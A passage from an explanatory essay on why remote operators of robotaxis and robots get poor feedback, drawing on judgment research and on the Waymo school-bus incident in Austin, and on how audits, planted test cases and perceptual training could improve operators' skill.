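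The random operator is right about 95% of the paths they approve, and the skilled operator is right about 99%. The difference is far larger among rejected paths: 5% of those the random operator rejected were bad, compared with 40% of those the skilled operator rejected. But neither operator ever finds out whether the rejected paths were bad.

Selective feedback can also make people too cautious. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook had people play a computer game in which some beans gave the player energy and others took it away. Players found out what a bean did only by eating it, so those who avoided a helpful bean did not discover their mistake. As a result, players learned to recognise the harmful beans better than the helpful ones. An operator who had one bad experience with sending cars across a centre line might likewise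 stop doing it and never learn that it is usually fine.

However, selective feedback doesn't always prevent learning. In *Constructivist Coding*, Ebba Elwin and colleagues (2007) found that people performed no worse after learning from selective, biased feedback. They had reconstructed their experience using general knowledge of the task, rather than just memorising the outcomes they saw. An operator may do the same by assuming that a rejected path into oncoming traffic would have ended badly. Such assumptions are reasonable when the operator's general knowledge is sound, but would be less reliable for failures caused by software quirks.

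Waymo's agents also miss feedback because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. In those cases the agent's advice is never tested, even if the agent had already decided what to advise. Seeing what the car did would help a little, but an agent who would have chosen differently would still not know which choice was right.

### When a judgment makes itself come true

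*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story by the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. The doctor was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting that they would fall ill, and he was always right. Kahneman and Klein explain that he was infecting the patients himself because he did not wash his hands.

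Every new case seemed to confirm the doctor's method, so more experience would only have strengthened his belief in it. If he had made predictions about some patients without touching them, fewer of those patients would have fallen ill, and he could have discovered that his touch was making patients ill.

A remote operator could make a less dramatic version of this mistake. Suppose an operator thinks a car is hopelessly stuck and tells it to stay put until someone can collect it. The record will show a car that needed collecting, whether or not it could have driven away. An operator who halts a robot arm because it seems about to drop something has the reverse problem. Halting the arm prevents the drop, so a correct judgment looks the same as a false alarm.

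Agents could learn from the answers that Waymo's cars don't use. Suppose an agent judges that a van is parked, but the car settles the question before the answer arrives. The answer has no effect on what happens, and the company could check the recording to see whether the van stayed, then tell the agent. This works better for questions of fact than for suggested paths, because nobody sees the result of a path that the car didn't take. These cases would also be easier than average, since the software could handle them without help.

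### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth called learning environments with good feedback "kind" and those with poor, misleading or missing feedback "wicked". In a 2015 paper, he and his colleagues made the distinction more precise by separating the setting where people learn from the target setting where they use what they have learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically.

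They describe six possible relations between the settings, using the example of a manager who relies on a test to choose job applicants. The last column of the table below adds examples of how each could arise in remote operation.

| Learning and target settings | Hiring manager | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Match exactly (kind) | The test predicts performance perfectly | A certain warning light always means the same fault |
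| Match apart from chance (kind) | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Vans with an empty driver's seat usually stay, but some leave early |
| Learning leaves out part of the target (wicked) | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | The operator never sees what would have happened on rejected paths |
| Target is only part of what was learned (wicked) | The strongest applicants stop applying and the manager doesn't notice | An update removes the easy requests and nobody tells the operator |
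| Partial overlap, with bias (wicked) | New staff get excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is | The car corrects poor advice, so the advice looks better than it is |
| Nothing in common (wicked) | The manager judges applicants by their looks | The operator judges how long a van will stay by its colour |

More experience will help if the only problem is chance, because an operator who sees enough vans will learn how often they leave early. It may not help at all if the problem is systematic. Giving each operator more robots lets them see rare failures more often, but it won't show them the results of rejected paths if they never see those results now.

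Hogarth and colleagues say that accurate judgments require a kind environment. This seems slightly too strong, given that Elwin and colleagues found no harm from selective feedback in their task. People can sometimes allow for missing information if they know what is missing. But Hogarth and colleagues point out that people tend to assume that what they have seen matches what they will face, and that even when they suspect a mismatch, they often can't tell how to correct for it.

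A kind environment can also be harder to predict than a wicked one. If vans left at random, an operator could see every outcome and still be unable to predict when the next one would leave.

### Passport officers

Passport officers face several of the same problems. They decide whether a photograph shows the person in front of them, or whether two photographs show the same person. Impostors are rare, and an officer who misses one will usually never find out. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes that the true scale of the impostor problem at the UK border is unknown.

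In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked passport-issuing officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In another test they were as inaccurate as a group of students, and on a standard face-matching test they did no better than the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was not related to how long they had worked or how much training they had received.

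Experience might teach so little because even an officer who missed every fraud would get little sign of a mistake. Suppose an officer checks 10,000 applications a year, ten of which are fraudulent. Missing 14% of those would mean one or two undetected impostors a year. An officer who accepted everybody would miss all ten, but would still be right 99.9% of the time.

Checking the output of face-recognition software is even closer to fallback work. The software searches a database and lists possible matches, and an officer decides whether any of them is the right person. As with a robot's request for help, a person makes the final decision when the software can't. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that officers who checked about 60 such lists a day were no better at the task than untrained students, and that errors occurred on about half of the lists. Checking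 more than 10,000 lists a year had apparently given the officers no advantage.

However, specialist facial examiners in the same study did 20 percentage points better than both groups, so the faces must contain cues that some people can use. Examiners may have learned to use those cues through their more extensive training, or employers may have selected people who were already good at using them.

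Neither study shows that poor feedback kept the officers from improving. Matching unfamiliar faces may be hard for anyone without a natural talent for it. But another experiment by White, Richard Kemp and colleagues, *Feedback Training for Facial Image Comparison* (2014), suggests that feedback is at least part of the reason. People became more accurate when they found out after each pair of faces whether they had been right, but the improvement carried over to new faces only for those who had started out poor at the task.

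Most things a remote operator has to recognise are probably easier to recognise than a stranger's face. The comparison with faces matters most for rare cases that look ordinary, where approving the robot's plan is nearly always right and a mistake usually has no visible consequence.

### A school bus in Austin

The best-documented case of this kind is a Waymo car that passed a school bus on a remote operator's wrong advice. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

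At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction with no physical divider, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

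Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

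The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer. The other traffic may have misled the agent, since there is ordinarily no need to stop for a bus that several drivers have passed without stopping. Transmission delay is unlikely to have been the cause, since it normally lasts a fraction of a second and the bus displayed its signals long enough for six vehicles to pass. The agent may also have seen a frozen or unclear picture.

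#### What the agent could have learned from the session

If the agent stayed to watch, the most obvious result was that the car passed the bus safely. Someone who believed the bus's signals were off would have seen nothing to contradict that belief, unless they noticed the stop arms as the car went by. Four drivers had already passed the bus and another followed, so they seemed to agree with the agent.

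The correct answer would have produced much better feedback. If the agent had said yes, the car should have stayed where it was until the bus switched off its lights and folded in its arms, and that change would have shown that the signals had been on. By saying no, the agent sent the car away before this could happen. Feedback in this situation clearly confirms right answers but also makes wrong ones look successful.

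The agent's answer may even have created some of the evidence that seemed to support it. A driver waiting behind the Waymo could have seen it leave and concluded that it was safe to pass the bus. The NTSB doesn't say whether this happened, and that driver might have passed the bus anyway.

Clear evidence of the mistake came from outside the session. The bus had external cameras, including some on its stop arms to record vehicles that fail to stop, and the Austin school district reported the incident. For the agent to learn from this, the district had to tell Waymo, someone at Waymo had to connect the incident with the remote session, and someone had to tell the agent. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether the agent was told. Most streets that robotaxis use don't have a camera that would show whether an operator's answer was right.

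Waymo has its own ways of finding mistakes. According to its recall report, the first known incident caused by the faulty software release happened on 22 September 2025. Waymo found it by monitoring cars in service, and it didn't lead to a citation. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often than before and traced the behaviour to the software. Waymo could use the same monitoring to find cases where agents gave wrong answers.

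#### What investigators have found since

The NTSB had not published a probable cause by early September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency has also added to its investigation a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed another stopped school bus in Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

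A second agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is examining whether Waymo's software fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the company said it had installed the fix on every affected car, and that the agency wants to know what caused them. In at least one of these later incidents, the car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote agent, but the agent gave the wrong answer. It would be useful to know how many of the others involved an agent, because better driving software would not by itself make agents' answers more accurate.

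### What company audits add

A reviewer who saw the stop arms in the recording could have marked the Austin answer wrong within minutes, even without a crash. This is the main advantage of audit feedback over outcome feedback, and all three companies that describe their audits in some detail could benefit from it.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and measures how correct and quick agents are. Team leaders hold monthly coaching sessions, using a sample of the agent's cases to correct gaps in knowledge. The contractor's supervisors and Waymo's managers together check the quality of work by agents abroad. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before returning to live work.

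At Tesla, experienced operators called remote assistance leads review randomly chosen requests and decide whether the operator who handled each one took the correct actions. If a review reveals a gap in knowledge, the operator stops live work to get extra coaching. Tesla's letter also mentions weekly audits of selected sessions, which measure how well operators recovered cars.

May Mobility's managers watch agents during their shifts and assess their accuracy, decisions and whether they follow procedure. The company also records agents' screens and searches a database of past sessions for ones an agent could have handled better. When it finds one, it turns the event into a training simulation and discusses it with the agent individually. Agents who repeatedly fail to improve can lose their jobs.

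Feedback from managers and reviewers addresses several faults of outcome feedback. A manager who is watching can correct an agent within seconds, before the next case arrives. The manager can also give a clear verdict on the agent's decision, whereas a safe arrival may have been luck. A reviewer can assess advice that the car never used, or an agent's decision to reject a path that was fine. Coaching is more useful if it explains which cues the agent should have used, since this kind of explanation helped people most in the lens model studies.

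#### How many mistakes an audit would find

Reviewers can't look at everything, and none of the three companies told Markey what share of cases they review. If a company reviewed a random 2% of the roughly 3,400 stops that each full-time Waymo post may handle in a year, it would review 68 stops. An operator who gave a wrong answer in 1% of stops would make 34 mistakes a year, and reviewers would find one about every 18 months. They would review that operator's handling of a failure that happens once per million miles about once in 70 years.

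Random samples are good for estimating how often operators make mistakes overall, especially if the company combines everyone's results, but they are a poor way to teach individuals about rare cases. A company could do this much better by reviewing every request that involves a school bus, an emergency vehicle or a railway crossing, and every request where the car rejected the agent's advice or soon needed help again. May Mobility partly does this by searching for sessions that agents could have handled better, although how much this helps depends largely on what the company searches for.

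Scheduled coaching can also be slow. If a monthly session covers everything since the last one, the average case will be about two weeks old. By then the agent may have handled more than a hundred others and will need the recording to remember it.

#### Agreement with rules and reviewers

An audit measures whether an operator agreed with a reviewer or a rule, which may not be the same as being right. For a school bus, the difference hardly matters because the law specifies when to stop and the recording shows whether the signals were on. In other cases, the reviewer or the rule is more likely to be wrong. An operator might keep a car waiting behind a van because the van's driver is walking back, even though the company's rules require the car to go round. A reviewer who didn't notice the driver would mark the answer as slow or wrong. An operator who learned from many such verdicts would become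 good at predicting what reviewers want.

Reviewers may also have learned from the same poor feedback as the people they assess. A colleague who shared the typhoid doctor's theory about tongues could have watched him work and approved of every step. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they can see what the agent could not, such as the next minute of video or a view from another camera. But knowing how a case ended can also bias them, as it did the students who rated the heart operation. One remedy would be for reviewers to decide on the right answer before watching the rest of the recording.

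TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025. It spent several days at one of the programme's sites and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry guide. The audit is evidence that Waymo trains and supervises agents as it says it does, but it doesn't show how often the agents' answers are right.

The consequences of a bad review could affect what operators learn. Immediate decertification makes a mistake very hard to ignore, but may also make agents reluctant to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Some might protect themselves by telling cars to wait whenever they are unsure, which would give them even less experience of what happens when a car goes ahead. Aurora says it focuses on investigating how an error happened, and it may change its tools or procedures as a result.

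#### Returning outcomes to operators

Companies could also tell operators more about how their decisions turned out. Mammography offers a partial model. US rules require clinics to follow up abnormal results and compare them with biopsy results, so radiologists can learn whether their suspicions were correct. The cancers they missed are harder to trace, because a woman with a normal result may later be diagnosed elsewhere.

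A robotaxi company has an easier task, because its cars keep recording after the agent has left. It could show each agent a short clip of what happened next and report whether the car used the advice, braked hard or needed more help. An operator who guides a humanoid through a whole chore already gets much of this feedback by staying until the end, and someone who chooses where a warehouse arm should grip a parcel can see within seconds whether it holds. A clip would give a prompt and fairly clear answer to many ordinary questions, such as whether a van was going to move, but it would be less useful after a mistake like the one in Austin. An agent who had overlooked the bus's stop arms could watch the car drive safely past and still think the answer had been right, unless a reviewer pointed out the arms.

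## Telling skill from confidence

An operator who learns from poor feedback still has intuitions. Kahneman and Klein write that a correct intuition feels no different from one that a mental shortcut produced. Operators therefore can't tell by introspection whether they have skill, and an employer may not learn much by asking them how sure they are.

### The illusion of validity

Kahneman first noticed the problem in his army work assessing officer candidates. In one test, described in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011), eight candidates who had never met had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall, and start again if the log touched the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper, and felt that they were seeing each man's true nature. When their observations agreed, they were completely confident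 and willing to predict that a candidate would be a star.

Every few months, the assessors learned from the officer training school how poor their predictions were, yet they felt almost as sure about each new candidate as before. This reminded Kahneman of visual illusions, which still look real to someone who knows they are false, and he called the experience the illusion of validity.

The feedback was slow but clear, and the assessors accepted that their predictions were generally poor, yet they still trusted each new one. An operator who receives a monthly accuracy figure might likewise believe it and still feel certain about the van on the screen. Kahneman's story is a recollection rather than an experiment, but Kahneman and Klein also cite research in which people's confidence was an unreliable guide to their accuracy.

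### Why weak evidence can feel strong

Kahneman describes confidence as a feeling that depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. People make a story from what they have seen and don't allow for what they haven't. In an hour at the wall, the assessors saw almost none of what would matter in combat, but nothing they saw contradicted their story.

Agreement between pieces of evidence justifies confidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a van is equally likely to be parked or queuing, and an operator has three signs that are each right 70% of the time. If the signs are independent and all indicate that the van is parked, the probability that it is parked is about 93%. If all three come from the same source, the probability is still 70%. In a remote session, the software's label for the van, its proposed path and the wording of its question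 may all follow from one classification. They will then agree even when the classification is wrong. Kahneman and Klein warn that redundant and flimsy evidence tends to make people too confident.

The drivers' decisions to pass the school bus in Austin may have been redundant evidence of this kind, since the later drivers may just have been following the earlier ones.

### Experience without improvement

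Psychotherapy is a good test of whether years of practice bring skill, because researchers can track patients' progress. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues studied 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre, using an average of 4.7 years of data per therapist. The 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily lives before every session, and the therapists could see the scores.

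The therapy worked about as well as it does in clinical trials, but the therapists did not get better at it. On average, their patients' improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations a year, or roughly one fewer successful patient in 148. About 39% of the therapists improved and the rest got worse. Slightly fewer of the more experienced therapists' patients dropped out after one or two sessions, so therapists may have become better at keeping patients without becoming better at treating them.

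The decline is too small to matter much. The lack of improvement is more surprising, because these therapists could see their patients' scores. But the centre let them use the scores as they saw fit, and some may have hardly used them. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one from 2022 that also found largely no link between experience and results. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found no significant relation between therapists' years of experience and their competence in role-plays, though it tested only 29 people. Therapists did seem to improve at another agency, which had a clearer system of feedback, so experience may help when the feedback is good enough.

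Therapists' own impressions are more favourable. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had kept developing over their careers. They also cite research in which therapists overestimated their effectiveness and failed to recognise cases that were going badly. These were different therapists from those at the counselling centre, so nobody has shown that the same people felt they were improving while their results stayed flat.

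### People who know their limits

The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because it could put them in danger. Kahneman and Klein say weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist giving opinions outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, knows when to send a question to a chemical engineer, or to a structural engineer who works with other materials. These professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

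Studies of confidence partly support Klein. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are almost perfectly calibrated, meaning what they consider 90% likely happens about 90% of the time. Like weather forecasters, they soon find out whether they were right.

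Remote operators have some of the same advantages. They follow standard procedures, and a Waymo agent loses certification after a mistake. But operators aren't in the car, so a mistake has consequences for them only if somebody notices it. They may therefore have a good sense of their limits with common problems such as double-parked vans, but a poor one with rare failures.

Kahneman was especially interested in professionals whose success at one task makes them overconfident about another. A financial analyst may be good at judging how well a firm will do commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skill in some tasks and none in others fractionated expertise, and think it is typical of professionals. An operator who has correctly approved thousands of paths has earned some confidence, but may feel just as confident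 about a failure that this experience did not prepare them for.

### Better than a newcomer, and better than a rule

To find out whether operators have skill, an employer has to measure their performance. Larrick and Feiler define expertise partly by reproducible superior performance, because an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without predicting anything correctly. The simplest test is to give experienced operators and newcomers the same recorded cases. If the experienced operators do no better, their experience hasn't taught them anything that helps with those cases.

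They should also do better than a simple rule. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) reports how well the 29 clinicians could tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The correlation between judgment and diagnosis was 0.28 for the typical clinician and 0.39 for the best. A formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44.

The obvious rule for a remote operator is to approve whatever the robot proposes, and its accuracy can be hard to beat. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 paths were bad, someone who approved everything would be right 95% of the time. The operator who was good at spotting bad paths approved 890 good ones and rejected 40 bad ones, so was right only 93% of the time. A company that looked only at accuracy would prefer the rule, even though it stops no bad paths.

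The company should instead count the two kinds of mistake separately and weigh them by the harm they do. This operator rejected 60 good paths and stopped 40 bad ones. That is worthwhile if approving a bad path does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, as it surely does beside a school bus.

Kahneman used another test on a firm that advised wealthy investors. If some advisers have more skill than others, the same people should tend to rank near the top each year. Kahneman ranked about 25 advisers by their results in each of eight years and correlated the rankings for every pair of years. The 28 correlations averaged 0.01, so the firm had been awarding bonuses for luck.

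A robotaxi company could compare its operators' audit scores in the same way, but a correlation near zero would not prove that they had no skill. Larrick and Feiler describe American football teams as all so good at assessing young players that none can consistently outdo the others, although any of them would beat novices. Stable rankings can also mislead, because an operator who always works quiet shifts may get easier cases. Testing operators and newcomers on the same cases avoids both problems.

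### Asking operators how sure they are

Employers could ask operators to put a probability on each answer, then check whether their confidence matches how often they are right. But an operator can pass this test without being able to tell safe paths from unsafe ones. If 950 of the 1,000 paths were safe, an operator who said "95% likely to be safe" about every path would be perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score, which forecasters often use, also reflects how well people tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a safe path as 1 and a bad one as 0, so lower scores are better. The operator who always said 95% would score about 0.048. If the operator who was good at spotting bad paths said 99% for the 900 approved paths and 60% for the 100 rejected ones, those figures would also be well calibrated, and the score would be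 about 0.034. The company could also use them to identify the 100 paths that deserved a second look. To calculate the score, reviewers would have to work out whether the rejected paths were safe, which may be difficult.

### Consistency on repeated cases

Consistency is easier to test because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. In Lewis Goldberg's study, the formulas that imitated the clinicians beat 25 of the 29, though the gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31 for the typical clinician. A company could build a similar formula from an operator's past answers. If the formula did better on new cases, inconsistency would be reducing the operator's accuracy.

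A person sometimes predicts more accurately than a formula based on their own judgments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, which pools research on such formulas, includes a study in which clinicians did so when estimating people's IQ from inkblot tests. An operator who outperforms the formula may be noticing something useful that it leaves out.

However, consistency can't identify the best person. In Lewis Goldberg's data, how closely clinicians followed a steady formula was unrelated to their accuracy. Agreement with colleagues wasn't a dependable guide either. Formulas based on clinicians whose judgments were close to the group's average did about as well as that average, while formulas based on clinicians who differed from it did either much better or much worse. A company that rates operators by how often they agree with reviewers could therefore mistake its best operator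 for its worst.

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure in 2003 that combines consistency with the ability to tell cases apart. They called it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a person's answers vary between different cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the same case comes up again. Researchers usually calculate both as mean squares, a standard measure of variation. Suppose an operator watches three clips twice and rates the danger each time from 0 to 10, giving 1 and 3 to one clip, 4 and 6 to another, and 7 and 9 to the last. Discrimination is 18 and inconsistency is 2, so the index, which is the first divided by the second, is 9. Someone who gave every clip a 4 and then a 6 would score zero, because their ratings don't vary between clips.

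A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. If the three clips showed a white, a grey and a black van, an operator who thought dark vans were dangerous could give the same ratings and also score 9. A high score therefore doesn't establish skill, though a low one is a reason to doubt it.

Results with the index are mixed. When 12 experienced golfers putted at a target, their ranking on the index correlated with their ranking for accuracy (0.68), although the index does not use the target's position. *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (2009) reports a less encouraging test, in which qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. The pilots were best at telling the scenarios apart, but the geography students were the most consistent.

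People can seem consistent just because they remember their previous answer. The researchers added a task to make remembering harder, and pilots with more flying experience then tended to score higher. This is somewhat encouraging, but experience is not the same as skill, as the psychotherapists show. Memory would be a particular problem when testing operators on rare robot failures, since few would forget a robotaxi in a flooded street.

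### What a short record can prove

Even a company that can mark every answer right or wrong needs enough cases to tell a good operator from a lucky one. If an operator is right with probability p each time, and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect record over n cases is pⁿ. Over three cases, an operator who is right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of a perfect record, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 22% chance.

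| Record | Operator who is right 90% of the time | Operator who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right out of 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| At least 8 right out of 10 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| At least 16 right out of 20 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

If 100 operators of the weaker kind each faced three rare failures, about 22 of them would get all three right. Those 22 and their managers could understandably think they were good at it. But if only one operator in five is of the better kind, an operator with a perfect record over three cases is still slightly more likely to be one of the weaker ones.

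Judging operators on short records is unfair to good ones too. An operator who is right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in three cases. A company that removed people from this work after a single error would lose more than a quarter of operators this good by the third case.

Twenty cases would distinguish fairly well between an operator who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time. But if a failure happened once per million miles, a full-time Waymo agent would take about 28 years to meet it 20 times. A smaller gap in skill would take more cases to detect, roughly 300 for 95% versus 90%. An operator's record can therefore be informative about ordinary requests, which come in thousands a year, but nearly worthless for a particular rare failure.

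Combining different rare failures would give each operator a longer record, but an operator with fractionated expertise might be good at some of them and bad at others. Combining different operators' records on the same failure works better. If 100 operators each handled three cases of it, the company could estimate their average accuracy to within about four percentage points, though it still wouldn't know which operators to rely on.

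When an employer can't identify the best judge, asking several people may be safer than relying on one. The average judgment of all 29 clinicians in Lewis Goldberg's study correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician. A company could send a strange case to two or three operators at once if the robot can wait safely for their answers.

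## Practice with replayed, simulated and planted failures

An operator who will meet a certain failure only three times in a career can also practise on recordings from the rest of the fleet. A failure that happens once per million miles would occur about 208 times a year across Waymo's fleet, and an operator could watch 15-second clips of all of them in 52 minutes. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators for much the same reason, and many never have one in flight.

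If training can supply the practice that live work doesn't, the lack of it in live work matters much less. But training has to meet the same two conditions as experience, which are that trainees get enough cases with prompt, clear feedback, and that the signs they learn are valid for real failures. A company can meet the first condition by paying for more cases and quicker feedback. The second is harder to meet, because even a library of thousands of examples may teach trainees to look for signs that don't appear in live failures.

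### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had planted one. As Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a message also appears if the screener misses a planted item.

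*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The machines were set to add a fake item to 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 of them every six months. The library held about 1,000 images for each type of machine, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Screeners found more of the fake items as the years went by, but the data couldn't show whether they had become better at finding weapons or had just got to know the images.

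Covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint, are a better check. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored higher on planted images also did better on covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

That doesn't prove that practice with planted images made anyone better, because good screeners may be good at both. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite more direct evidence: detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't.

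Remote operators' work suits this method well. Waymo's agents already join each case without having seen the previous minute, so a recorded case could look like any other request, and the software would not send the answer to a car. A full-time post may handle roughly 3,400 stops a year. If Waymo added planted cases equal to 3% of that number, each post would get about 100 a year, or two for each of 50 kinds of rare failure. An operator would see each kind about 28 times as often as a live failure that happens once per ten million miles, though two examples a year is still very little to learn from.

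Planted cases may be more useful for finding out who already has the skill. Buser and colleagues found that scores based on about 100 images were reliable enough for a rough comparison of screeners, with about 70% of the variation reflecting real differences rather than chance. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 images on average. If operators differ as much as screeners do, a company could learn roughly who handles rare failures well within a year, while live cases could take decades. The company would have to plant harmless cases too, because the airport's scores counted only the planted weapons that screeners found, so someone who stopped every bag would have got a perfect score.

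### Looking harder or seeing better

Planted cases can help people find rare things without teaching them what those things look like. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls, where only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays through the task, each with a T and feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. They improved most at finding a letter when it appeared in all the planted displays, and didn't improve when it appeared in none, although they didn't clearly get worse either.

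Everyone in these experiments already knew what a T looks like, so the practice seems to have helped mainly by leading students to expect the letter that the researchers planted most often. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling that letter but didn't check more shapes overall. In a final experiment, the benefit for that letter was about the same whether or not students got feedback on the planted displays. Across both groups, students found 79% of those letters, up from 71%.

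This would be useful to a remote operator, but it wouldn't be expert intuition. If a company often planted school buses, operators would probably check for stop arms more readily. It would help less when an operator doesn't know what a particular hesitation by the robot means, and perhaps not at all with a washed-out road if the company had never planted one.

When failures are rare, feedback can make people less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches for common and rare targets. It confirmed that people want more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. This shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so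 the average shift may be too high.

Kahneman and Klein say people need prompt feedback to develop reliable intuition. An operator who gets it after thousands of routine approvals correctly learns that most paths are safe, but may then be slower to object to one that isn't. A short burst of practice with frequent failures might counteract this. In one 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed fewer rare targets after a block of trials in which half contained a target and all came with feedback. A company could run a similar session at the start of a shift, but would have to test whether the effect lasts for eight hours.

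### Hundreds of examples in an hour

Philip Kellman, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed perceptual learning modules to teach people to recognise patterns quickly. A module shows one short example after another. The learner classifies each one and immediately sees the right answer. The examples vary and seldom repeat, so learners can't succeed by memorising them. Many modules also track each learner's speed and accuracy, and return sooner to the categories the learner finds difficult.

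Kellman and Mary Kaiser tried this with aircraft instruments in *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training* (1994). Non-pilots looked at a panel of dials and chose a description of what the aircraft was doing. After an hour or two of practice, they were as accurate as pilots with an average of about 1,000 hours of flying, and faster. Pilots who used the module also became much faster. The module taught only one part of a pilot's job, but for that part it provided far more relevant cases per hour than flying does.

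Several of an operator's judgments look suitable for this kind of practice. Operators could view hundreds of stopped vans and judge which are parked and which are queuing, or view hundreds of dropped parcels and judge whether each bag has torn. The signs are visible, and the rest of each recording shows the correct answer.

Similar training has worked for people whose job is to search images. At two European airports, screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week with software that adjusted its difficulty to each person. At first they were much worse at finding bombs than guns, but after six months they found both about equally well. They also got better at finding items that were not in the software's library but had similar shapes. Colleagues who were supposed to spend the same time on older training programs improved only slightly or not at all, so the choice of examples probably matters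 as much as the hours of practice. One of the researchers had developed the more successful program, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

J. David Smith and colleagues (2005) found that practice helped less with new items. They had people practise finding targets in complex images, then replaced the familiar targets with new ones from the same categories, and accuracy fell sharply. The screeners may have done better because their new items looked so much like the old ones. An operator who had practised with full-sized yellow school buses might recognise another one in any city but miss a minibus used as a school bus.

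### Telling people what to look for

People need fewer examples if someone can tell them which cue to look for. Hatcheries sort day-old chicks by sex, a skill that was said to take years to learn. Experts sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar used a very experienced chick sexer's advice to work out where to look and which shape mattered.

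They then showed 18 photographs, including rare and difficult types, to people who had never done the job. Before any instruction, these beginners were right about 60% of the time. The researchers then told the beginners where to find a particular structure, and that it bulges in males but is flat or hollow in females. Their accuracy rose to 84%, about as good as that of professional sexers on the same photographs.

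Brief instructions could replace much of the experience that the judgment seemed to need because a valid cue existed and an expert had already found it. The beginners still could not have done the job of the professionals, who handle live chicks and take less than half a second to look.

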